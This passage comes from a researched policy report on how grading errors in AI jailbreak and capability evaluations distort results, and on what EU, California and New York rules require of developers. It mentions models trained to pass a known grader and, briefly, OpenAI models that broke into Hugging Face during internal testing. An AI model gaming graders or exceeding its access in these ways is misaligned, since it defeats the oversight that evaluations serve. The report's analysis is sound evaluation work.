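Blinding guarded this review against bias towards the grader or the labeller, but nobody rechecked the 516 responses on which the two had agreed. The review could therefore only raise the grader's apparent accuracy, the problem the FDA describes in diagnostic studies. If a recheck had found jailbreaks in 3% of the 330 responses that both had passed, the false negative rate would have been about 27% instead of 23.6%. Timm and colleagues published both sets of results, so readers can see how much the review changed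 them.

The miss rate also depends on the mix of flagged and unflagged responses in the sample. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, the sample was chosen to include roughly equal numbers of each. Human reviewers found jailbreaks in 58 of the 206 unflagged responses, or 28%. If that share held in a run where the grader flagged only one response in five, the grader would miss more than half of all successful jailbreaks.

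The grader's false negative rate is unknown for the more robust models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because the final labels contain no successful jailbreaks among the 100 responses randomly sampled from each. The first labels included five for GPT-5.5, all of which the grader missed, so relabeling changed its false negative rate on that model from 100% to undefined. Timm and colleagues argue that error rates are similar enough across models for comparisons between them to hold, but they could compare false negative rates only for Gemini and Grok. Finding no jailbreaks in 100 responses does suggest that at most about 3% of attempts against each model succeeded, so there were few for the grader to miss.

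### Why a mandate has to fix the definitions

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three models with harmful requests in English and Hausa. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 1,440 responses, and human experts checked 270 of them. The paper reports a false positive rate of 3.7% ("rarely too strict") and a false negative rate of 9.6% ("misses 1 in 10 violations") for the judge.

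Those percentages use the wrong denominator. The paper states that the judge missed 26 violations, and 26 is 9.6% of all 270 responses. Likewise, 3.7% of 270 is 10 false alarms. Together they account for the 36 disagreements implied by the reported 234 matches. The paper also reports that 94.4% of the judge's "unsafe" verdicts were correct, which is enough to reconstruct the table:

| | Human: unsafe | Human: safe |
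|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 167 | 10 |
| Judge: safe | 26 | 67 |

The judge wrongly flagged 10 of 77 safe responses and missed 26 of 193 unsafe ones. On the standard definitions, its false positive rate is 13.0% and its false negative rate is 13.5%. The reconstructed table also gives a kappa of 0.692 between the judge and the human labels. Said and Sani report the same figure as the agreement between their two human experts, so it probably describes the judge's agreement with the human labels instead.

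The difference matters when the rates are used to correct a result. If the same judge flagged 15% of a safer model's responses, correcting with the published rates would give a true unsafe rate of 13.0%, while correcting with the standard ones would give 2.7%. The difference also affects the paper's conclusion that its attack success rates are lower bounds. With the standard rates, the judge understates the true rate only when the true rate is above about 49%. The lowest rate in the study, 23.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus on Hausa requests about the future, would fall to about 14% after correction if the judge made errors there at the same rates.

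Dividing the number of unsafe responses a grader misses by all responses is most misleading when unsafe responses are rare. If 2% of responses are unsafe and the grader misses half of them, a developer could report a "false negative rate" of 1% instead of 50%.

That figure would satisfy a mandate that asked for error rates without defining them. The mandate would need to specify what counts as a positive, which responses go in each denominator, and whether the human labels were recorded before or after any review of disagreements. With the four counts of true and false positives and negatives, a regulator could calculate the rates itself, as with agreement between human graders.

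## Comparing results from developers who grade differently

Two developers can define their error rates the same way and measure them honestly, but still publish scores that rank their models in the wrong order, because each raw score includes the mistakes of that developer's grader.

### What makes two scores comparable

Two scores are comparable if the gap between them is good evidence of a gap between the models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for this. The first is conceptual coherence, which means it makes sense to compare the quantities the scores estimate. In a drug trial, for example, it would not make sense to compare the share of patients alive two years after a new treatment with the share alive three years after the old one. The second is measurement validity, which means each score estimates its quantity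 accurately. Grading errors undermine measurement validity. If two developers' rubrics define "unsafe" differently, their scores lack conceptual coherence even if both graders apply their rubrics perfectly.

Scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to grading, such as the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model, in which one method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and the other on 31%. The same classifier judged both. But the first method produced 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, while the second produced only one. A request that works on 1% of single tries will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

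Results also depend on the test items. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that an answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. A model that answers such questions looks unsafe on this test but might do well on one with better items.

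A regulator doesn't have to require developers to run their evaluations identically. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep grading the same in every comparison, but says prompts and settings can vary with the purpose of the test. When the purpose is to find out what each model can do, a prompt that works well with one model and badly with another reveals little about the second model's ability. Two developers may therefore have good reasons to prompt their models differently, but those reasons don't apply to grading.

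### How error rates can reverse a ranking

Suppose developers A and B run the same safeguard test and each grade 10,000 responses from their own model:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe responses | 400 (4%) | 600 (6%) |
| Grader's sensitivity | 95% | 60% |
| Grader's false positive rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Unsafe responses flagged | 380 | 360 |
| Safe responses flagged | 192 | 47 |
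| Reported unsafe rate | 5.7% | 4.1% |

B's model gives unsafe responses one and a half times as often as A's, but B reports a lower rate. B's grader misses 240 unsafe responses, while A's misses 20. A's grader also marks more safe responses as unsafe, which widens the gap between the reported rates.

More data would not help. With 10,000 responses per developer, the gap between the reported rates is already more than five times its standard error, so a significance test would strongly support the wrong conclusion. The graders' overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either, because A's grader classifies 97.9% of responses correctly and B's classifies 97.1% correctly.

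The example also shows why a developer might hesitate to improve its grader. If B switched to a grader as good as A's, its reported unsafe rate would rise from 4.1% to 7.6% with no change in the model. A reader who didn't know about the switch would think the model had become much less safe.

A single grader can cause a similar distortion if it makes different errors on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are each unsafe 50% of the time and the grader is right on 80% of responses from both, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if the grader had a sensitivity of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second.

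This has happened with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely. Both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook these responses for harmful ones, but they rarely made this mistake with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* calls the general problem "model shift" and attributes it to differences in how models write. This problem is the reason to break validation results down by tested model, which Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend.

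### Grading errors in the OpenAI–Anthropic joint evaluation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI used StrongREJECT v2, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, with 60 prohibited questions in about 20 variations each (OpenAI, 2025). Some variations translated the question into another language, and others added misleading instructions. An autograder scored each response for "badness", and the main measure covered only the most harmful tenth of attempts. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

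OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of this gap came from the autograder. It usually graded blunt refusals correctly but often misgraded responses that declined or redirected the request more subtly. In one prompt, a landlord who despised babies, old people and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants while staying within anti-discrimination law. The autograder passed Sonnet 4, which refused to advise on discrimination, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria such as credit and rental history and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone. The autograder made such errors on every model, but more often on the two Claude models.

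The choice of measure probably made the problem worse, because it counts only the tenth of responses with the highest badness scores. If an autograder wrongly gives a safe response a high score, that response is likely to be included.

OpenAI's conclusion is fairly credible because it corrected a result that had favoured OpenAI's own models. But OpenAI did not publish the autograder's error rates for each model, so readers cannot calculate how much of the gap remained. The review did not change the larger gap between these four models and the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on which jailbreaks succeeded much more often. A flawed grader can still support a comparison when the difference between models is large.

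OpenAI also warned that it was not aiming for exact comparisons, partly for reasons unrelated to grading. In one test, it replayed conversations that its red team had designed to defeat OpenAI's own models, so the test may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. In another, it left out developer messages, a layer of instructions that Claude models do not have. Including them would have raised the scores of some OpenAI models, and better grading would not have settled whether the comparison was fairer with or without them.

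Researchers have since compared several judges on the same responses. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, found that judges' verdicts correlated only moderately, even among judges of the same type. Disagreement over individual responses does not necessarily change a ranking, because it may affect all models about equally. But *Style Over Substance* (2026), which used eight judges, found that the models' safety ranking depended on the choice of judge, and also on random sampling alone.

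### The Virology Capabilities Test

A score can also mislead even when every answer is graded correctly. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests how well models solve problems in laboratory protocols. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe how OpenAI used the test in its report on o3. OpenAI had the models choose a single correct answer from a list, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested that the newer model was no better at virology.

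SecureBio recommends a harder form, in which the model must identify all the correct answers. When SecureBio tested both models this way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier form may be saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between strong models.

This effect comes from the scoring format and is not a grading error, since software can mark both forms against an answer key without making a mistake. But the consequences for a regulator are similar to those of a grading error, because the single-answer scores hid an improvement in a dangerous capability.

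The format would matter even more in a comparison between developers. OpenAI's o3 scored 15 points lower on the recommended form than on the single-answer form, although a small part of this drop may be because OpenAI used an early version with slightly different questions. Someone who compared o3's 59% on the single-answer form with another model's 44% on the recommended form would see a large gap between two models that might be equally capable. Comparisons with people have the same problem. When Reed and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's single-answer score with human experts' scores, they had to note that the experts had taken the harder form.

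OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer form. SecureBio published its recommended method only later, so OpenAI could not have been expected to follow it. Even with the disclosure, though, readers could not convert 59% into 44% or discover that o3 had improved until someone ran the test again.

### When a regulatory decision depends on a comparison

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a comparison between scores can relieve a developer of obligations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models, allows a developer to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The model must meet three conditions:

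- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

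If the model qualifies, the developer does not need to have independent external evaluators test it for that risk before release, or to give outside evaluators free access to study that risk afterwards. If it qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can skip the six-monthly updates to its Model Report. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer may not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and Model Report either.

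The test mostly compares a developer's own models with each other. A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have passed a full risk assessment, and the developer must know enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that developers know this about their own models, but to use anyone else's model, they need all the information required for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that releases Haiku, Sonnet and Opus together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it may not have to repeat all the work for Sonnet.

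The reversal between A and B is therefore unlikely to arise here in its original form, but a developer that changes graders between models can produce the same effect. Suppose a reference model shows a dangerous capability on 40% of tasks, and a grader with 95% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate scores it at 39.2%. A year later, the developer's new model shows the capability on 46% of tasks, but the developer now uses a stricter grader, with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. The new model scores 37.3% and appears to meet the benchmark condition. If the developer regraded the old responses with the new grader, the reference model would score 32.6%, and the increase would be obvious.

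The Code partly protects against this. The developer must justify its claim in the Model Report and allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors. The Code also requires evaluations to have internal validity, which changing the grader would arguably undermine. But the rules for "similarly safe or safer" models do not explicitly require the same grader for both scores. A regulator could close this gap by asking the developer to grade both models' responses with the same version of the same grader.

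Another exemption in the Code can depend on comparing results from different developers. A model is exempt from the cybersecurity commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The developer does not need inside knowledge of the downloadable model, and the commitment itself gives no method for comparing the two. A developer that compared its own graded score with the one published by the other model's developer could wrongly conclude that its model is exempt, or that it is not.

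### What disclosure leaves undone

Disclosure helps readers decide whether two scores are comparable, but it does not change the scores. If A and B both published their graders' error rates, a careful reader would see that B's grader misses far more and would distrust the ranking, but someone who looked only at the scores would still compare 5.7% with 4.1%.

Some problems would not show up in a description of the grader. By reading responses, OpenAI found that its autograder misjudged Claude more often than it misjudged o3. Publishing the autograder's full prompt and model version would not have revealed this. An overall error rate would not have revealed it either, because it would have averaged the errors on Claude with those on OpenAI's models. To make scores comparable, someone has to do further work with the responses or with human labels.

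### A common grader

The simplest remedy is to grade both models' responses with the same grader. In the example, each developer's grader could score both sets of responses:

| | A's responses | B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| A's grader | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| B's grader | 2.9% | 4.1% |

Either grader puts the models in the right order when it grades both. The misleading comparison used A's result from the top row and B's from the bottom row. A common grader does not need to be very accurate to get the order right, because its errors affect both models in the same way, but it can still misstate the size of the difference. The true gap is 2 percentage points, but it measures 1.9 with A's grader and 1.2 with B's.

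Using a common grader works only if it makes the same kinds of errors at the same rates on both models. In the joint evaluation, OpenAI used one autograder and one set of questions for every model, and the comparison was still misleading. Someone therefore has to check the common grader against human labels for each model separately.

The choice of grader could also be contentious, because a grader from one of the developers might favour that developer's models through self-preference. Developers that knew which grader the regulator would use could also train their models to write responses that it passes, whether or not those responses were safe. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping the grader confidential and replacing it from time to time, but after each replacement it would have to regrade older models' responses to keep their scores comparable.

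A shared grader also can't make different tests comparable. If developer A asked its model about household chemicals and developer B asked its model about phishing emails, grading the answers the same way would not show which model was safer.

### Cross-grading a shared set

Developers could instead keep their own graders and also run them on a shared set of responses. Suppose a government institute assembled 1,000 responses, of which 300 were unsafe. At the error rates in the example, A's grader would flag about 299 and B's about 184. The gap would show that the graders differ greatly in strictness, even if nobody knew which responses were unsafe.

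If the shared set had human labels, the institute could also tell which grader was more accurate and calculate both graders' error rates using the same definition of "unsafe". When developers validate their graders separately, their error rates may not be comparable, because each developer uses its own labellers and rubric.

The shared set would need responses from both developers' current models, since a grader's error rate on one model's responses may not hold for another's. The labels would also need to be secret, because developers who had them could tune their graders to do well on those 1,000 responses without improving on the rest. An institute could keep the labels to itself and still give each developer its results.

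Cross-grading costs much less than testing every model again, and developers can keep the graders they designed for their own tests. But it only measures the difference between graders, so someone still has to use that measurement to correct the published scores.

### Statistical correction

If each grader's error rates are known exactly, the correction formula from the section on false positives and false negatives gives the true rates, 4% for A and 6% for B. No one has to regrade, and the developers can keep their different graders.

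In practice, the error rates are estimates. If each developer measured them on 200 safe and 100 unsafe responses, the corrected gap would be 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 4.8. The correction would remove the false conclusion that B's model is safer, but it would not establish that A's model is safer. Each developer would need more than twice as many labels to rule out a gap of zero.

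Using the same grader for both models gives a more precise comparison here. If A's grader scored both sets of 10,000 responses, the gap of 1.9 points would be about five times its standard error, while the corrected gap is 1.4 times its standard error. This advantage disappears if the grader treats the two models differently, as in Fiedler's mathematics example.

Correction also doesn't make rates comparable when developers use different rubrics. Suppose A's labellers count any procedural detail as unsafe, while B's count only complete instructions. Each corrected rate could be accurate by its developer's own definition, but the two would measure different things. To compare them, a regulator would first have to make the developers label their validation samples under the same rubric.

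### Regrading by the regulator

A regulator can avoid these problems, and the need to trust developers' error rates, by obtaining the responses and grading them itself. It can apply one rubric to all developers, use human experts where an autograder is unreliable, and check whether a different grader changes the ranking.

The regulator would need far more responses than developers routinely provide. Under the EU Code, a Model Report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five responses would include no unsafe ones about 82% of the time for A's model and 73% of the time for B's. Experts who made no errors would have to grade about 1,900 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Code allows for regrading on this scale, because the European Commission's AI Office can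 ask for more responses.

The developer must also have kept the responses. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that evaluators often cannot fix a faulty comparison afterwards without very detailed logs of their experiments. For their own paper, Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs were insufficient. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model's responses and the judge's assessments, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. With the judge's logs, a regulator could look for responses that its own grader and the developer's assessed differently, and find out why.

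Regrading has two main drawbacks. Responses from a weapons test may contain hazardous information, so the regulator needs secure storage and staff with suitable clearance. Regrading also can't correct for differences in how the developers ran the test. If developer A gave its model search tools and ten attempts while developer B allowed one attempt without tools, the regulator would have to run the test again to compare the models.

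### Shared metadata

Two related projects aim to make differences between evaluations easier to see. One of them, Every Eval Ever, is a common format and public database for evaluation results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that each record describes who produced a result and how, which model they tested, what settings they used and how to interpret the score. Contributors can also attach the model's individual responses. They can leave fields blank, because the organisers would rather have an incomplete record than none.

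IBM Research reports that scores on nominally identical tests can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. In one case, researchers at Hugging Face found conflicting scores for the same LLaMA model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After a lengthy investigation, they traced the conflict to different evaluation harnesses, the software that runs a test and grades the answers. When results conflict, Every Eval Ever keeps both records visible, so readers can start by comparing how each score was produced.

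*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that combines these records with information about models and benchmarks. The tool flags cases where two reports of the same model's score on the same measure differ by more than 5%, and lists the settings that differed. Its more detailed view also shows the configuration of any LLM judge. Several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model in 181 cases, and in 94 of these (52%) the scores differed by more than the threshold. The tool does not account for sampling variation, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

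The tool can give such warnings only when at least two parties have tested the same model. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. If A and B each tested only their own model, the tool would have no second score for either model and could not detect the reversal.

The tool also cannot check whether a grader is accurate. Its reproducibility check looks for settings such as temperature and maximum response length, so a result can pass without naming the grader. Reuel and colleagues designed the tool to show gaps in reporting, and it does not correct scores or assign pass marks.

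The individual responses, which are optional in a record, may be its most useful part for grading. Anyone who has them can apply the same grader to results from different developers. A developer could safely publish the responses to a test of general knowledge, but not to a test of weapons capabilities, so only a regulator or another trusted body could regrade those.

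## What laws and regulatory codes require

As of December 2026, no law or official code in the European Union, California, New York or China expressly requires developers to report how often their graders make mistakes. The EU comes closest, because developers that have signed its Code of Practice must describe how they scored their evaluations. China instead prescribes much of how the grading must be done.

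### Binding law and voluntary code in the EU

The EU's AI Act binds every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, must also evaluate their models and document their adversarial testing. Following the safety chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice is a recognised way to show compliance with these extra duties, and developers that don't sign must show compliance another way. The chairs who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

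Whether or not they sign the Code, these providers must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. They must describe their evaluation strategies and results in detail, including "evaluation criteria, metrics and the methodology on the identification of limitations", according to *Annex XI*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act's list of required documents. A rubric is arguably an evaluation criterion, and a grader's known unreliability is arguably a limitation. But the list doesn't mention graders, and "limitations" could equally mean those of the model.

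The Act has a separate regime for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires their documentation to cover validation and testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data and the metrics used to measure accuracy. "Validation" here means checking the AI system, so a company could meet the requirement without checking whatever graded the system's outputs.

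### What a Model Report must contain about scoring

Measure 7.3 of the Code is more specific. It requires signatories to give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks, and to describe "how the model evaluations were scored". They must also describe the tasks, how they drew out the model's full abilities, and how its scores compare with human baselines and across versions.

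To meet the scoring requirement, a developer could write only "A language model scored each response from 0 to 10," which describes how it scored the evaluation but leaves out the grader's version, prompt and rubric. The AI Office would have good grounds to ask for more, because the same measure covers "any information relevant to understanding" the results. In the AI Security Leaderboard, for example, the grader missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks that people had identified. A reader who didn't know this would misunderstand the biology result, so the measure seems to cover the grader's error rate.

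The Code's recitals, which guide its interpretation, partly support this reading. Signatories agree to interpret the measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. But they also agree that the detail in reports should be proportionate to the risk, and that small and medium-sized companies may give less. A developer could therefore argue that a full validation study is too much detail for a test that barely affects its conclusion, though this would be harder to argue for a test that the conclusion depends on.

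Measure 7.1 also covers grader identity, but indirectly. It requires signatories to describe how a model has been used and how they expect it to be used, including in the "evaluation of models". If a developer uses one of its advanced models as an LLM judge, the judge's Model Report should mention this. The tested model's report might not, so the AI Office may have to read the two together. A small classifier built only for grading would probably have no Model Report, because it is not a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

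The Code calls for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but it does not mention the grader's verdicts on them. Without the verdicts and the rubric, the Office could judge the responses itself but could not tell whether the developer's grader had graded them the same way. Even with the verdicts, five responses would reveal little, because a grader that is wrong on 10% of responses would make no mistakes in a sample of five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The Office would have to ask for a larger sample to check the grader.

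### How far the rules on scientific rigour reach

Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Code defines internal validity, the most relevant of these to grading, as results that are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. A developer that has never compared its autograder with human labels would struggle to show that its results meet this standard, because it would not know how accurate they were.

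The glossary's examples of how a signatory could demonstrate internal validity include avoiding labelling bias, particularly where people do the labelling, "through blinding or reporting inter-annotator agreement". Inter-annotator agreement is another name for inter-rater agreement, the only one of the four items that the Code names. But avoiding labelling bias is only an example, and a developer could do it by blinding its graders instead of reporting agreement. The glossary doesn't specify a statistic either, so a developer that reported agreement could choose whichever measure looked best.

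The examples do not include validating an autograder. The closest is "detailed inspection of trajectories and other outputs", where a trajectory is the record of the steps an AI agent took. Inspection can expose a faulty grader, as it did when OpenAI found that its autograder had misjudged Claude models in the joint evaluation with Anthropic. But a developer can inspect outputs without labelling them or counting the grader's mistakes.

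Reproducibility has more to do with grading than external validity, which concerns whether test results predict the model's behaviour outside the test. Signatories can demonstrate reproducibility by securely giving the AI Office enough evaluation data, code and documentation of their methods. The code for an automated evaluation would normally contain the grader's prompt and settings, so it could identify the grader more precisely than any written description. Sharing these materials is only one option, though, and the others include peer review and the use of public tools. A reproducible result can also be wrong, because a grader may miss the same third of unsafe responses on every run.

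The Code exempts the lighter evaluations that signatories carry out during development, such as automated evaluations, from the requirements for rigour in Appendix 3. Signatories use the results to help decide whether to investigate a risk further, so a grader with a high false negative rate could delay a closer look. Signatories must still carry out a full assessment before they put the model on the market, which limits the damage.

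Grading errors should also affect the safety margin a developer leaves. The Code requires signatories, when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, to include a margin that accounts for limitations and uncertainties in their assessments, and to describe it in the Model Report. Suppose a developer treats a capability as dangerous once a model shows it on 60% of tasks, and the graded result is 55%. If the grader has a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 2%, the corrected figure is about 64%, which is above the limit. A developer that knew these error rates could not reasonably call a five-point margin sufficient. The Code does not prescribe this calculation, but it gives the AI Office a reason to ask what the margin accounts for.

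### When the information arrives and who sees it

Signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions except where national security law requires them. A signatory that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. The interim version must justify why the risks are acceptable, but it need not include the material required by Measure 7.3. For about three weeks after a launch, the Office could therefore have a developer's conclusion without a description of how the developer scored the tests supporting it.

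Signatories must also update a Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification no longer holds, for example because of a development suggesting that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. This duty would seem to apply if a developer discovers after release that its grader missed many dangerous responses, but it would not apply to a small grading error that left the conclusion intact.

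Measure 10.1 covers records that the AI Office receives only if it asks. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment. A decision to use one grading prompt after trying twelve could qualify, although the Code does not define "key". Signatories may wait until the Office asks before they gather the records of these decisions in one place, but if nobody ran a validation study, they will have none to provide.

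The public gets much less information. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and signatories can skip it for "similarly safe or safer" models.

A developer may submit no Model Report for a model it tests but never releases, because the duty to submit one depends on putting the model on the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that this is a structural gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, yet the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in internal testing. If the developer had graded those models' safety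 tests badly, the EU's routine reporting would not have shown it.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's powers, which include demanding documents, obtaining access to models, requiring corrective measures and fining a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

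The European Commission can find out about grading most directly by demanding information. Article 91 of the Act, whose official text is on the Commission's *Article 91* page, lets it request the documentation that providers must keep and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. It could therefore ask for the counts of true and false positives and negatives behind a grader's error rates, even though no rule requires developers to volunteer them. The Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, which would give a developer reason to use the standard definitions of those rates.

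If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The Office can also do this to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Before it asks for access, it may discuss internal testing with the provider. If the provider has no validation records, a poor answer about its grader could therefore give the Office grounds to run its own evaluation.

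*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the practical rules. The European Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which would make it harder for the provider to learn the Commission's test items and train its next model to pass them.

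When the Commission appoints an outside expert to carry out an evaluation, the regulation also requires it to consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with an AI provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare their interests. The Code includes a similar independence standard for outside evaluators, but neither the regulation nor the Code applies these tests to the people who grade a developer's in-house evaluations.

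It is less clear whether the Commission could obtain the grader itself. The access power covers "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a separate classifier that scores the model's responses is hard to describe as part of that model. The Commission could instead demand the grader's prompt, labels and validation results under Article 91, or grade the responses with its own method.

### What the first requests asked

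The Commission began using these powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. An interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, also places them in that week. Other reports mention 29 August and 1 September, which are the dates of later public statements. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), Virkkunen posted about the requests on the weekend of 29 August, and the Commission commented on 1 September.

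Reports also differ on which companies received which questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Euractiv reported that the figure of more than 30 applies to questions about copyright, while the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, offers a likely explanation: providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, the part of the Act that requires model evaluations.

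On safety, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they act on outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. None of these accounts mentions grading, but the Commission has not published the letters, so the additional questions about evaluations could have covered it.

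*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later went back to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's safety incidents, asking how many there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices. It also describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and two other civil society groups. The groups object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results. Verifying those claims would have to include checking the grading, since a developer can honestly report results that a faulty grader produced.

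### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. The only information in them about who did the grading is the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer could write "A third party took part in our biological evaluation" whether outside experts graded every response or only wrote a few questions and the developer's own model did the grading. The law does not require the developer to describe its graders, validate them, or report their error rates or agreement.

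The summaries also cover only tests for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A test of whether a model helps with bioweapons would normally qualify, but a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a distressed user would not, even though expert graders may disagree more about the chatbot's responses.

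Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model's capabilities have reached dangerous thresholds and how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. If an accepted standard required developers to validate their graders, a developer would have to explain how it had dealt with that standard, but could still choose not to adopt it. Developers also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. These summaries partly fill the gap that the EU leaves for unreleased models, but they are not records of grading.

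SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may discourage misleading scores. Suppose a developer knows that its grader misses half of all dangerous responses but announces that its model almost never gives them. The state's attorney general could argue that this is misleading and seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the law exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that never measured its grader's errors would find it easier to claim good faith than one that measured them and ignored the result, although it might still have to explain why it was reasonable not to check. Requiring developers to validate their graders would remove this advantage.

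Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The unredacted version includes grading details only if the developer put them in the document.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have required large developers to record their safety tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure" and to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

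Replicating an evaluation requires knowing how the original evaluator graded the responses, so this duty would have covered grader identity in some detail. For an autograder, the developer would probably have needed to record the model version, prompt, settings and rubric. It would not have needed to record error rates or agreement, because another evaluator can repeat a test without knowing either. The duty required developers to keep records but not to publish them or send them to the state. Its main effect would have been to ensure that evidence existed if an investigation began.

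Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and amendments in 2026 removed the duty and replaced most of the text with provisions modelled on SB 53. Large developers will have to publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments, much as in California. The two laws therefore require about the same for the four grading items.

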